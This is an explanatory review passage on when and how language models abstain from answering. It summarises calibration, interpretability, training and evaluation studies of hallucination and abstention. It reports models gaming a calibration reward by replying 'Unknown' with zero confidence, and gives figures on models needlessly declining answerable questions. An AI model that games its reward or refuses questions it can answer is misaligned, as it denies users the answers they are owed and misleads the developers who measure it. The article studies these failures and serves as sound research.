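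The finding about calibration has held up better. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a simple correction fixed most of the problem. The researcher divides all the raw scores by the same number before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a model has two options and scores one 8.2 points above the other. Its uncorrected confidence is 99.97%. Dividing the scores by 4.1 reduces the gap to 2 points and the confidence to 88%. Kumaran and colleagues found that 4.1 was the best divisor for GPT-4o, and after the correction its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average. A DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights needed a divisor of 29.3. The correction never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, provided each question has the same few options and the scores differ in a similar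 way, so it mainly brings confidence closer to accuracy without adding information about which answers are wrong.

There is less later evidence on P(IK). In Google's Gemma 3 27B, probes could not predict the model's confidence from its activations at the end of a question, before it had seen the answer options. This does not refute the earlier findings on P(IK), because confidence in a multiple-choice answer also depends on the other options. A model may well be able to predict whether it can name a prize-winner without being able to predict how plausible the wrong names will seem.

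### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced a different signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that depends on whether the model recognizes a name. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default. Some of its features promote a reply such as "I can't answer that" unless other features suppress them. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the refusal and the model answers.

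This works well for complete strangers and for very famous people, but it can fail for names in between. Lindsey and colleagues use the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example. If a user asks for the title of one of his lesser-known papers, his name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model has not learned the title. The model then gives whatever title sounds likely.

The mechanism responds to a person's name, but the user wants a particular fact about that person, and a model can easily recognize the name without knowing the fact. A scientist's name may appear in thousands of documents and her birthday in only one, and Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get that kind of fact wrong. Similarly, Marie Curie's name would suppress the refusal in a question about her non-existent third Nobel Prize. If this mechanism causes many false answers, a model should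 make up more facts about moderately well-known people than about people whose names it doesn't recognize. Lindsey and colleagues traced the mechanism in one model on selected prompts, so their work doesn't show what share of false answers it explains.

### Whether confidence drives the decision

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence when choosing to answer or abstain. Their experiment had four phases and used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, the DeepSeek model and a Qwen model with 80 billion weights. They left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

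In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers had converted to four-option multiple choice. One asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The researchers recorded each model's corrected confidence in the option it chose. The models could not yet abstain, so a decision to abstain could not have influenced this measurement.

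The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly where its earlier confidence had been low. The researchers also tested whether other factors explained its choices, such as the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia could supply the answer. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. But even with all of them combined, the statistical fit scored only 0.139 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, leaving much of GPT-4o's abstention behavior unexplained.

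Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only modestly, from 63.7% to 69.1%. The model gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

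In the third phase, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma, whose weights are public. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it had only a slight preference. They averaged its activations for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one to get a direction of increasing confidence. They then shifted Gemma's activations along or against this direction on 500 other questions.

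Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Each push was at most 6% of the size of the activations, so this is good evidence that a fairly small internal difference can decide whether Gemma answers.

This result is weaker evidence that the difference represents confidence in being right. The researchers built the direction by comparing Gemma's preference for an answer with its preference for abstaining, so it may partly represent a readiness to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between abstaining and answering, and 26% from a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But Gemma outputs whichever option has the highest probability, so a shift of probability away from abstaining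 is almost the same thing as abstaining less, and we can learn little from the 67% about its cause.

The pushes also did little to improve Gemma's choice of which answers to withhold. Its abstentions rose from 7.0% to 66.5%, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. It withheld many right answers and gave many wrong ones.

### Decisions under an instructed threshold

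In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to estimate their confidence silently and to answer only if it was above a stated threshold. They repeated the 1,000 questions with thresholds from 0% to 100%.

The models did abstain more as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. To describe how far each model departed from the instruction, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain,

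*T*₅₀ = *shift* + *scale* × *confidence*.

A model that follows the instruction exactly has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so the switch happens where the threshold equals its confidence.

| Model | Scale | Shift | *T*₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious by this measure, and it switched gradually between answering and abstaining. At 80% confidence, the fitted formula gives it a 30% chance of abstaining when the threshold is 20% and about a 75% chance when the threshold is 80%. DeepSeek follows the instruction most closely, but the figures in the last column leave out an adjustment for question difficulty. That adjustment is small for GPT-4o and large for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's close match may not hold for easy questions.

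Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats a wrong answer as worse than an unnecessary abstention. Another possibility is that the model used a different measure of confidence from the one they analysed. The instructions asked it to rate its confidence silently, while the analysis used confidence calculated from its probabilities. When the researchers collected self-ratings separately, these correlated with the calculated confidence at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The self-ratings also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for calculated confidence. GPT-4o may therefore have followed the instruction more closely than the table suggests, but with a less accurate estimate of its confidence.

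Accuracy is a simpler check because it doesn't depend on how confidence is measured. With a threshold of 90%, a model told to answer only when its confidence meets the threshold should get at least 90% of its answers right, if it follows the instruction and judges its confidence well. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the threshold. The threshold controlled how many questions the model answered much better than it controlled how accurate the answers were.

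The wording of the instructions also mattered. With the instructions used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. How often a model abstains under one set of instructions is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will abstain under a paraphrase.

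### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

All the questions in that experiment had answers. A model faces a different problem when a question has none, because it must notice something about the question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used three sets of questions, half of them answerable:

- KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, for example about unsolved problems or future events.
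- SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage and asks plausible questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
- MuSiQue asks questions that need facts from several documents. In the unanswerable ones, a necessary document is missing.

The researchers measured which way a model leaned before it produced its first token. They collected 17 tokens that often begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The margin for a question *x* is

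Δ(*x*) = *z*answer(*x*) − *z*abstain(*x*),

where *z*answer is the raw score of the highest-scoring token that begins an answer and *z*abstain the raw score of the highest-scoring token that begins an abstention. A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

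The models' margins partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time. However, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin that favoured answering, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The opposite mistake was just as common. Averaged over the ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. For Qwen 3.5 9B the figure was 45%, and that model gave few false answers partly because it declined so often. The models were poor at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but they had no general bias towards answering, even though the study sets out to explain why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

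To find which parts of a network matter to the decision, Nguyen and colleagues used a method called causal gating. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. All of these components add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much each one adds to the final margin. Nguyen and colleagues gave the most promising components a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the gates:

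1. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued training with an added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed, they called its component "abstention-promoting".
3. They went back to the result of the first step and instead added a pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open, they called its component "commitment-promoting".

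Gates on irrelevant components followed the pressure. The components whose gates did not follow it made up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier in the network. At 70% of the way through the layers, they outnumbered the abstention-promoting ones by about 2.5 to 1 on average. The running total moved towards answering for the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. On those questions, later layers then pushed it sharply towards abstaining. On questions that the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the correction was too small.

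The evidence for two opposing groups of components is weaker than the evidence for this timing. A component's label depends on how its effect on answerable questions compares with its effect on unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method labels it "abstention-promoting", even though it favours answering in both cases and does so more strongly when the question is unanswerable.

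When the researchers tested the two groups directly, the results only partly supported their labels. Tripling the outputs of the abstention-promoting components cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, and tripling those of the commitment-promoting components raised them to 41.8%. But when the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. If these components simply promoted answering, removing them would have made the model abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the components also help the model separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and that this separation collapses without them.

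### What a policy trained on the circuit gains

If the circuit contains information that the model fails to use, another program might use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to read how much each component of the circuit adds to the margin and estimate the probability that the question is answerable. The system abstains when the estimate is too low. It decided correctly on 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% for a rule that follows the sign of the margin.

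The choice of components mattered, since a similar policy that read random components from outside the circuit was right only about 69% of the time. But the circuit is not the only source of the information. HaMI, an earlier method that reads the model's full activations, was right about 79% of the time.

Most of the gain came from answering questions that the model would have declined for no good reason. The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following error rates:

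| Question set | Unanswerable questions answered, margin rule | Same, trained policy | Answerable questions declined, margin rule | Same, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

The policy prevented most false answers on KUQ, made little difference on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled the number of false answers on MuSiQue. A stricter threshold would prevent more false answers but cause more unnecessary abstentions. The policy would still be an improvement on the margin, because on average it separates answerable from unanswerable questions better at any threshold. Its success on KUQ may depend partly on how the questions are worded, since a question about an unsolved problem or a future event often sounds different from an ordinary one. On two question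 sets not used in training, the policy's average gain was 6.9 points.

The two cases that Nguyen and colleagues examine in detail also raise doubts about what counts as a false answer in the question sets. In one, a passage reports that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures returned. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects the false premise. The other question, which KUQ labels unanswerable, asks whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that they could, which may be too confident but is hardly an invented fact. So some of the 27% are probably reasonable replies.

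### Failures of control and failures of knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination on unanswerable questions as a failure of control, not of knowledge. The margin's 81% accuracy on random pairs does not establish this, because the signal might be missing on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. The KUQ result is better evidence, because the policy caught most of the unanswerable questions the model would have answered, using only numbers the model had already computed and no added facts about the world. So for at least some false answers, the model had the information it needed to abstain but did not use it.

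This explanation fits less well when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered, to test whether the activations contained more information about correctness than the model's confidence did. Given a random pair of answers, one right and one wrong, the probes ranked the right one higher 59% of the time, and the model's confidence did so 62% of the time. They found no sign that Gemma had better information about its errors and ignored it. Better control would not help much with such questions, because Gemma had little information about whether its answers were right. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their claim.

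The known-name mechanism combines both kinds of failure. The model hasn't learned the paper's title, and the familiar name suppresses the refusal it would otherwise have given. More training text might supply that title, but a familiarity test that responds to the fact as well as the name would let the model decline whenever it doesn't know a title.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to the most capable current systems. Apart from GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model, the experiments on abstention used open models with at most 80 billion weights, and both main studies measured the decision at a single token. A model that reasons at length can start to answer, then detect that a document is missing and decline. Even without long reasoning, most of the replies that contradicted their margin in Nguyen and colleagues' study began as answers and then turned into abstentions.

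The mix of questions was also artificial, because half of those in Nguyen and colleagues' study had no answer, probably a far higher share than most users ask. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the error rates stayed the same, the trained policy would give about 3 fewer false answers and about 180 fewer unnecessary abstentions than the margin rule, so its main benefit would be that the model answers more questions.

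Researchers could learn more about ordinary ignorance by applying the gating method to answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as those in SimpleQA. If a policy trained on the resulting circuit caught many errors that the model's own confidence missed, failures of control would also explain some invented birthdays. Kumaran and colleagues' probes suggest that the policy would catch few such errors, at least in Gemma.

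## Methods that make a system abstain

Developers can train a model to express doubt, add a check that withholds doubtful answers, or connect the model to a search engine to fill some gaps in its knowledge.

### Training a model to say it is unsure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trace part of the problem to ordinary fine-tuning. If every sample reply contains an answer, the model learns to answer even when pretraining never taught it the fact. The researchers first have the pretrained model answer every question in the training set. They then write a training example for each question that contains the question, the correct answer and a line asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. After training on these examples, the model can answer a new question and report whether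 it is sure, which lets a system withhold the unsure answers.

Zhang and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On a multiple-choice exam, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 68.9 with this method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Two smaller models gained less than one point on the same exam, and on another test with unfamiliar subjects, one of them did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning.

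The labels are rough because they depend on a single attempt. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and the method then trains it to be sure of those guesses. In another version, the researchers asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This version generally worked better, but it always marks half of the questions as unsure, regardless of how many the model can answer.

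### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward for correct answers so that confidence matters too. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

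A wrong answer scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 − 0.2² = −0.04 at 20%. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero. To see why this doesn't pay, let *p* be the probability that an answer is right. The expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right, and the expected reward is then *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability honestly. Even a 30% guess has an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

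Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. With RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reached an accuracy of 62.1%, close to the 63.0% of a model rewarded for correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with the correctness-only reward. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the gaps were 21 and 46 points. That is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap is still too wide for anyone to rely on the model's stated confidence.

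Calibration alone doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons of a right and a wrong answer to familiar questions, RLCR's stated confidence favoured the right answer 69% of the time. The ordinary model's stated confidence did no better than chance, but the average probability of the tokens in its answer favoured the right one 72% of the time. A developer could therefore have ranked answers to familiar questions equally well without RLCR by using token probabilities, and calibrated them afterwards. On unfamiliar questions RLCR did better, scoring 68% against 60% for token probabilities.

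### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect such rewards to the answer threshold. A quiz could pick a threshold *t* at random, set the matching penalty for errors, *t* / (1 − *t*), and count the model's answer only if its stated confidence is above *t*. Tan and colleagues prove that a model never gains from a dishonest confidence or a deliberate error if its reward is an average of the quiz scores over all thresholds. The average can be weighted, and a weight of 2(1 − *t*), which favours low thresholds, gives exactly the RLCR reward.

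A small change can remove this protection. If the confidence penalty is twice as large, an honest answer has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one-half. A model with a 30% chance of being right then expects −0.12 from an honest attempt, and would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on a version of the questions with missing paragraphs, and obtained these accuracies:

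| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double confidence penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking because they count such a reply as a wrong answer. But the doubled penalty amounts to an answer threshold of 50%, so someone who wants the model to abstain might consider "Unknown" the right reply to many of the hard questions.

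But this defence doesn't explain all the results. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems, although a model trained on correctness alone solved 53% of them. On another set, accuracy hardly changed. The collapse may occur because a model that fails often early in training learns to stop trying, and then no longer produces the correct answers that would earn a higher reward. The comparison included only small models, so larger ones may collapse more or less often.

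### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Users can learn little from a low confidence score about why a question is difficult. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights to abstain when a question has no answer and to explain why. In one problem, cos(arctan(*x*)) = *x* and the model must find *x*² + *y*. A good reply points out that the problem never defines *y*.

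The model first imitated 4,600 sample replies written by a larger model. It then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the required format, the rewards were:

| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
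| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On a test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the original model declined 9.4% of the unanswerable ones, and the trained model declined 68.1%. The trained model gave the right explanation for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6% for the original. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined only 52.2% of them, but it was far less likely than the trained model to decline a question that had an answer.

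When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining an answerable problem, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones, compared with 20.4% with the penalty. To see why the penalty matters, suppose a problem is equally likely to be answerable or not. If it is answerable, the model has a 50% chance of solving it, and if it isn't, the model has an 80% chance of explaining why. Trying to solve the problem has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Declining has an expected reward of 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.43 without the penalty and −0.07 with it.

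The same penalty discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. If a problem has an answer that the model can't find, a wild guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to spot defective questions but doesn't learn to recognize the limits of its own knowledge.

Liang and colleagues say that the model keeps its performance on answerable questions, because its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and almost never declined an answerable one, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the gain in abstention without further training. The model then declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 23.2% of the answerable ones.

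### Semantic entropy

Developers who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the wording doesn't work well, because there are many ways to give the same answer. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and developed it further in 2024. The method has four steps:

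1. Sample several answers to the question, letting the program draw tokens at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "Born in June 1912" implies "born in 1912", but not the other way round, so these go into separate groups.
3. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.
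4. Abstain if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model gives five answers when asked for the capital of Australia: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney". As strings of text they are all different, so each has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61. After grouping, Canberra has a share of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, which gives

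*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

If the model gave five different dates for a stranger's birthday, the entropy would be 1.61 even after grouping. With a threshold of 1, the system would answer the question about Australia but not the one about the birthday.

### Errors that a model repeats

If the model answered "Sydney" all five times, the entropy would be 0 and the system would give the wrong answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, so it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. A model can easily learn such mistakes from text in which many people share a misconception, and taking more samples doesn't help detect them.

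*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of uncertainty on a small Gemma model. On questions from a science quiz, semantic entropy ranked a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 75% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the model repeated the same mistakes, although the comparison doesn't show how often it did.

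Repeated answers can also mislead when a model has documents to read, because it may ignore them and rely on an association it learned in training. If a user asks who runs P&G and supplies articles that don't mention its chief executive, the model may give the same remembered name every time. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Twin Worlds* by replacing the names in the question and documents with invented ones. If the documents support an answer, the model should give the matching invented name. They repeat this with three sets of invented names, and the system abstains unless at least two of the results correspond to the original answer.

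On a set of questions whose documents were misleading or missing information, GPT-5.1 abstained 16.4% of the time when the test was agreement between repeated samples, and 70.1% of the time when real names were replaced with invented ones. Replacing names works only when the answer should come from supplied documents. If "Australia" becomes an invented country that no document describes, even a model that could have answered "Canberra" has no information from which to answer.

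### Setting a threshold on labelled questions

A system that uses semantic entropy still needs a threshold above which it abstains. Conformal abstention sets that threshold using questions with known answers, and it works with any measure of uncertainty. In the version by Xu and colleagues, a developer first decides what share of questions the system should answer.

Suppose the developer has 999 labelled questions and wants the system to answer 60% of new ones. The model answers all 999, and the developer sorts them by uncertainty, from lowest to highest, and uses the 600th value as the threshold. If a new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its uncertainty is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 60% chance of being at or below the threshold, however good or bad the uncertainty measure is.

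The quality of the measure matters for how many of those answers are right. Let *n* be the number of labelled questions, *c* the number that the model got right, 1 − *α* the share it should answer, and 1 − *β* roughly the share of its right answers that fall at or below the threshold. Xu and colleagues derive

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − *β*) / (1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*.

If the model got 500 of the 999 right, and 450 of those were among the 600 it would answer, the formula gives about 74.8%, which is 450 out of 600 (75%) minus a small allowance for chance. The system would withhold the other 50, a tenth of the model's right answers. If the uncertainty measure were unrelated to correctness, about 300 of the 600 answers would be right, and abstaining would not improve accuracy.

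This second guarantee is less strict than it looks, because the formula treats the model's accuracy on the labelled questions as its true accuracy. With 999 questions, the two will usually be within about 3 percentage points, but with 100 they can differ by about 10. A stricter procedure would calculate a margin of error for the accuracy of the answers it lets through and choose a threshold that meets the target even at the low end of that margin. Both guarantees are also averages over all questions, so a system that meets a target of 75% could be right 90% of the time about geography and much less often about medicine.

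To improve the uncertainty measure, Xu and colleagues examined how much the MLPs in each layer, which are thought to store many of a model's facts, changed a token's activations. They also checked whether this change turned the activations in a new direction, and whether that direction was typical of questions the model had answered correctly. They then trained a separate program to combine these signals with the model's token probabilities. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75.0% of the answers that passed the threshold were correct, more than with any of the other measures.

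The comparison favours their method, because it was trained on labelled examples from each set of questions and the other measures, in the main results, were not. It also needs a lot of labelled data, using half of each set for reference examples and another 30% for training. The program may also have partly learned which types of question the model tends to get right in a particular set, which would be less useful for other questions. Kumaran and colleagues examined the activations of a larger Gemma model and found no useful extra information about errors. The two studies used different questions and signals, so they don't directly contradict each other.

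### When new questions are different

The guarantees depend on a condition called exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the labelled questions together with the new ones, nothing would show which were which. A hospital that sets its threshold on questions about common illnesses can't rely on that threshold when patients start asking about a new drug. The new questions may be harder, and the model's uncertainty may not rise enough to reflect this. The share of questions the model answers can also change.

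A threshold set on one collection of questions may not work on another. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for halting a model's reasoning when a mathematics problem lacks necessary information, while interrupting no more than a small share of solvable problems. One method used a probe that read the model's activations, with a threshold set on a collection of school problems. For two models with 14 billion weights each, it wrongly halted 3% and 6% of solvable problems from the same collection, but between 31% and 41% on two other collections. This increase did not occur on a third new collection.

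The researchers' own method searched the written reasoning for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and halted the model when their frequency passed a threshold set on the same school problems. On the two difficult collections, it wrongly halted the model on only 3% to 6% of solvable problems. It caught between 76% and 86% of the unsolvable ones, fewer than the probe did. The method needs access only to a model's reasoning, not its activations, but it can't help when that reasoning doesn't mention that anything is missing.

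### Whether search removes the need to abstain

A search engine can supply a birthday that a model never learned, but not the winner of a World Cup that hasn't taken place. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones asked about unknown facts, such as the 2030 World Cup. Others contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with similar ones that had answers.

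Search raised the models' accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. The study concludes that search harms abstention, but most of this fall comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose rate more than halved. The other eight models declined an average of 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, so search did little harm to their abstention but didn't improve it either.

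Questions with missing context were the hardest, and with search the models declined only 22% of them. A search for the capital of Georgia finds many pages about Tbilisi, and each looks like support for an answer, even though the question could be about the US state. Xie and colleagues also point out that people mostly write about what they know. Few pages explain that nobody knows a particular fact, so a model that finds no answer may search again instead of declining.

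The researchers sorted the unanswerable questions by what the search had found. When every relevant document suggested that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When every relevant document seemed to support an answer, they abstained 16% to 20% of the time. The documents may not explain the whole difference, since an obviously unanswerable question may also be more likely to bring up pages that discuss the problem. When the researchers added ten artificial documents for each question, explaining why it had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, which they suggest is because the search often ranked these documents too low for the models to see.

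Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt worked better, raising the average abstention rate for six models from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Search reduces one reason for abstaining, gaps in the model's knowledge, but the system still needs a way to recognize questions that no document can answer.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what a developer needs, what they cost to run, and how many right answers they withhold.

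| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per question | Guarantee | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Weights and labelled questions | One short reply | None | Right answers the model marks as unsure |
| RLCR with a threshold | Weights and labelled questions | Some reasoning about confidence | None for a trained model | About 1 point of accuracy, plus right answers below the threshold |
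| Abstain-R1 | Weights and unanswerable questions with explanations | None | None | About 10 points of accuracy on answerable questions |
| Semantic entropy | The model's replies | Several full replies, and comparisons between them | None | Right answers when the samples disagree |
| Conformal abstention | Labelled questions and any uncertainty score | That of the score | Share answered and, approximately, share right, if new questions are similar | A tenth in the worked example |
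| Search with examples of abstaining | The prompt and a search tool | Searches and longer prompts | None | About 2 points of accuracy, compared with search alone |

The losses in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best overall. A fair comparison would use the same model and questions, and adjust each method until it answered the same share of them.

A developer with access to the weights can train the model once instead of sampling several answers to every question. Training makes most sense when the developer also has many examples of the questions users will ask. RLCR suits a system whose users need different thresholds, because the developer can change the threshold without retraining. Abstain-R1 is better for a tutoring program or a help desk, where users need to know what is missing from their question.

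A company that can reach a model only through its provider's interface has fewer options, but it can combine them. It could compute the semantic entropy of five answers and use the conformal procedure to set a threshold on several hundred of its customers' past questions. Its rate of answering would then be predictable until the questions changed, and it would have to label new ones and reset the threshold. This method would miss errors that the model repeats. If the model answered "Sydney" all five times when asked for the capital of Australia, the customer would still receive that answer. The company would therefore need another check, such as comparing each answer with a trusted document.

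## How abstention is measured

A developer who has trained a model to abstain still has to find out whether it abstains on the right questions. An ordinary exam can't show this because it counts only right answers. A test of only unanswerable questions can't show it either, because a program that outputs "I don't know" to everything would get full marks. Even when a test includes both kinds of question, which model ranks first can depend on how the test scores errors and abstentions.

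### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets and tested 20 leading models of the time. Some of the questions have unknown answers, leave out necessary details or rest on false premises. Others are subjective, such as whether Lyon is a nicer city than Marseille, or involve outdated information, such as who governs a country that has held an election since the model's training ended.

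Kirichenko and colleagues define abstaining as refusing to answer definitively, so a model can abstain without saying "I don't know". A reply that describes Lyon and Marseille and leaves the choice to the user would count as abstaining.

Making models larger did little to improve their abstention. A larger model mainly stores more facts, which don't help with a question that has no answer. More surprisingly, reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training specifically covers. A likely cause is that the training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives no credit for pointing out that a problem is defective.

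A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), examined reasoning models' outputs on unsolvable problems and concluded that the models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, reasoning training makes models less likely to decline a problem after noticing a defect in it, which Nguyen and colleagues would call a failure of control.

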